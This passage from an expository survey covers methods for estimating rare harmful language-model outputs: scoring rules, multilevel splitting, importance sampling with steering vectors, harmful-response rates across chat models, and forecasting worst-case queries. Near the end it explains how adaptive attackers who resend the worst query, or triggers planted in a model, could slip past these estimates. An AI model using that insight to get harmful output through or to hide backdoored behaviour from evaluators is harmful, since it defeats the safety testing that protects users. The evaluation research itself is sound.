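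Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that needs no adjustment. For a true probability t and an estimate s, it is

t^(α−2) × ∫ₜˢ (u − t) / (u + ε)^α du

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when s is zero. The number α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. When α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low scores almost the same as one ten times too high. When α is 2 and ε is zero, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's score. Like log loss, the rule is *proper*, which means that nobody can improve their expected score by misreporting their estimate.

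Parulekar and Liu compared the earlier methods with a new one on the same networks and input distributions. The new method adapts *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations and measures how far the target token's logit falls below the highest other logit in each. It keeps the 40% with the smallest gaps, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy at random without letting its gap exceed the largest among those kept. It repeats this until the target's logit is the highest. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round. An event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is roughly one in a billion.

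The table gives the average scores for networks with one, two and four layers, in that order.

| Method | α = 1.5 (symmetric) | α = 2 (underestimates cost more) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Extrapolation, two independent parts | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
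| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

Without an adjustment for zeros, importance sampling now does much worse than extrapolation. Part of the change may come from a bug fix by Parulekar and Liu that improved the extrapolation method's results. The size of the gap depends heavily on ε. At the value used in the symmetric column, an estimate of zero adds about 30 points if the true probability is one in a billion and about 3,400 if it is one in 100,000. The large averages therefore mostly reflect how often a method returned zero.

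Multilevel splitting does best when the score penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, though only narrowly for the two-layer network. When the score penalises underestimates more, extrapolation beats it on all three networks because extrapolation tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. That tendency might reasonably make extrapolation preferable for someone checking for a catastrophe, but perhaps not for someone who has to investigate every alarm.

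The true probabilities in this comparison are uncertain. A target with a probability of one in a billion comes up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate of its probability has a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed targets that came up fewer than 20 times, multilevel splitting no longer had the better symmetric score on every network. It kept its advantage when they gave the rarest remaining targets extra weight.

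The method is also slow. On the two-layer network, one estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for extrapolation and one to two minutes for importance sampling.

A more serious weakness is that the sampler draws activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, so its estimate depends on how much probability that distribution gives to values far from the data. Parulekar and Liu compared several distributions on 12 hard targets. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. Their usual distribution, in which extreme values are more common, produced one such error, and an even heavier-tailed one produced none. Ordinary inputs provide very little information about which distribution is right.

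If an adversary changes the input distribution, the fitted distribution of activations is wrong and has to be refitted to the new inputs. Some of the activations that the sampler reaches may also not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as evidence to combine with other tests, not as certified limits on harmful behaviour.

All these experiments use random strings and single-token outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) is closer to ordinary use because it estimates how often whole responses show some severe behaviour under a stated distribution of prompts. It covers ten models with published weights, as well as commercial models accessible only through an online interface. Its estimates agreed closely with those from plain sampling where plain sampling was feasible. Its estimates of much smaller probabilities could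 not be checked this way, so their accuracy is unknown. As in the earlier experiments, the results depend on the chosen prompt distribution, which an attacker need not follow.

### Rare responses to a single prompt

So far the randomness has come mainly from the inputs, but a language model normally picks its tokens at random too, so even a fixed prompt can lead to a rare harmful response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models 313 harmful requests. They first generated one response to each request by always choosing the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 responses to each. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful response.

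| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which responses were harmful, and at this scale even its rare errors matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear in the last column for that reason alone. Olmo's result of 17.9% suggests that the judge was more accurate than this, at least on that model's responses, because an error rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have produced a higher figure.

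Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the responses to avoid sampling 10,000 of them every time. They added a vector to the model's activations that made harmful responses more likely, sampled from this altered model, and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Extreme ratios make the estimate noisy, so they kept the altered model fairly close to the original, for example by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. With 500 responses they could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would contain a harmful response only 5% of the time.

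The method of Liu and colleagues samples only from the original model. It generates many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy some and drop others. Suppose there are 100 partial responses, each representing 1% of the probability, and one seems likely to become harmful. The method might replace it with ten copies that represent 0.1% each, and reduce the other 99 to 90 that represent 1.1% each. At the end, it adds up the shares of the harmful responses to estimate the probability of harm. The model's internal activations help to identify which partial responses to copy. A poor choice makes the estimate noisier, but it is still correct on average.

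Both methods assume a fixed prompt, so they don't limit what an adversary could achieve by rewording it. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer can test perhaps a thousand queries before releasing a model that will receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response to it shows the harmful behaviour, to forecast the highest such probability among the later queries. These probabilities give some information even about queries that produced only harmless responses in the test.

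Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the value to expect for the worst of n queries. The scaling rule is

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

for some positive constants c and k. The left-hand side is the log loss that the model would incur if the harmful behaviour occurred. According to the rule, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies this loss by the same factor. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a log loss of 20 bits, a probability of about one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has 16 bits. The factor is then 0.8, so the worst of 10,000 should have 12.8 bits and the worst of 100,000 about 10.2 bits, or a probability of one in 1,200.

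The rule comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest values of −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability, follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it.

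In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For four versions of Claude, the researchers then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the result for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the tests of the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close.

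The average error in the worst-query tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the scaling rule.

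The rule was more accurate than the simpler method at forecasting how many queries would have an elicitation probability above a given threshold when no test query exceeded it. With 1,000 test queries, the rule's forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 on average, and the simpler method's by a factor of about 10,000. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete responses and looked for key words in them. The rule correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

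Harm is possible even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also used 1,000 test queries to forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who did not learn from the model's answers, and left those who do for future work. An attacker who learns from the answers could send the worst query repeatedly. In the example above, that query has a one-in-1,200 chance of producing a harmful response, so about 3,600 attempts would give a 95% chance of getting at least one.

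The rule would probably also fail to predict behaviour caused by a planted trigger. It extends a smooth trend from the ten worst test queries, and queries without the trigger may show no trend towards that behaviour. If one query in a million contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing it. The forecast for a million queries would then be based only on the model's behaviour without the trigger.
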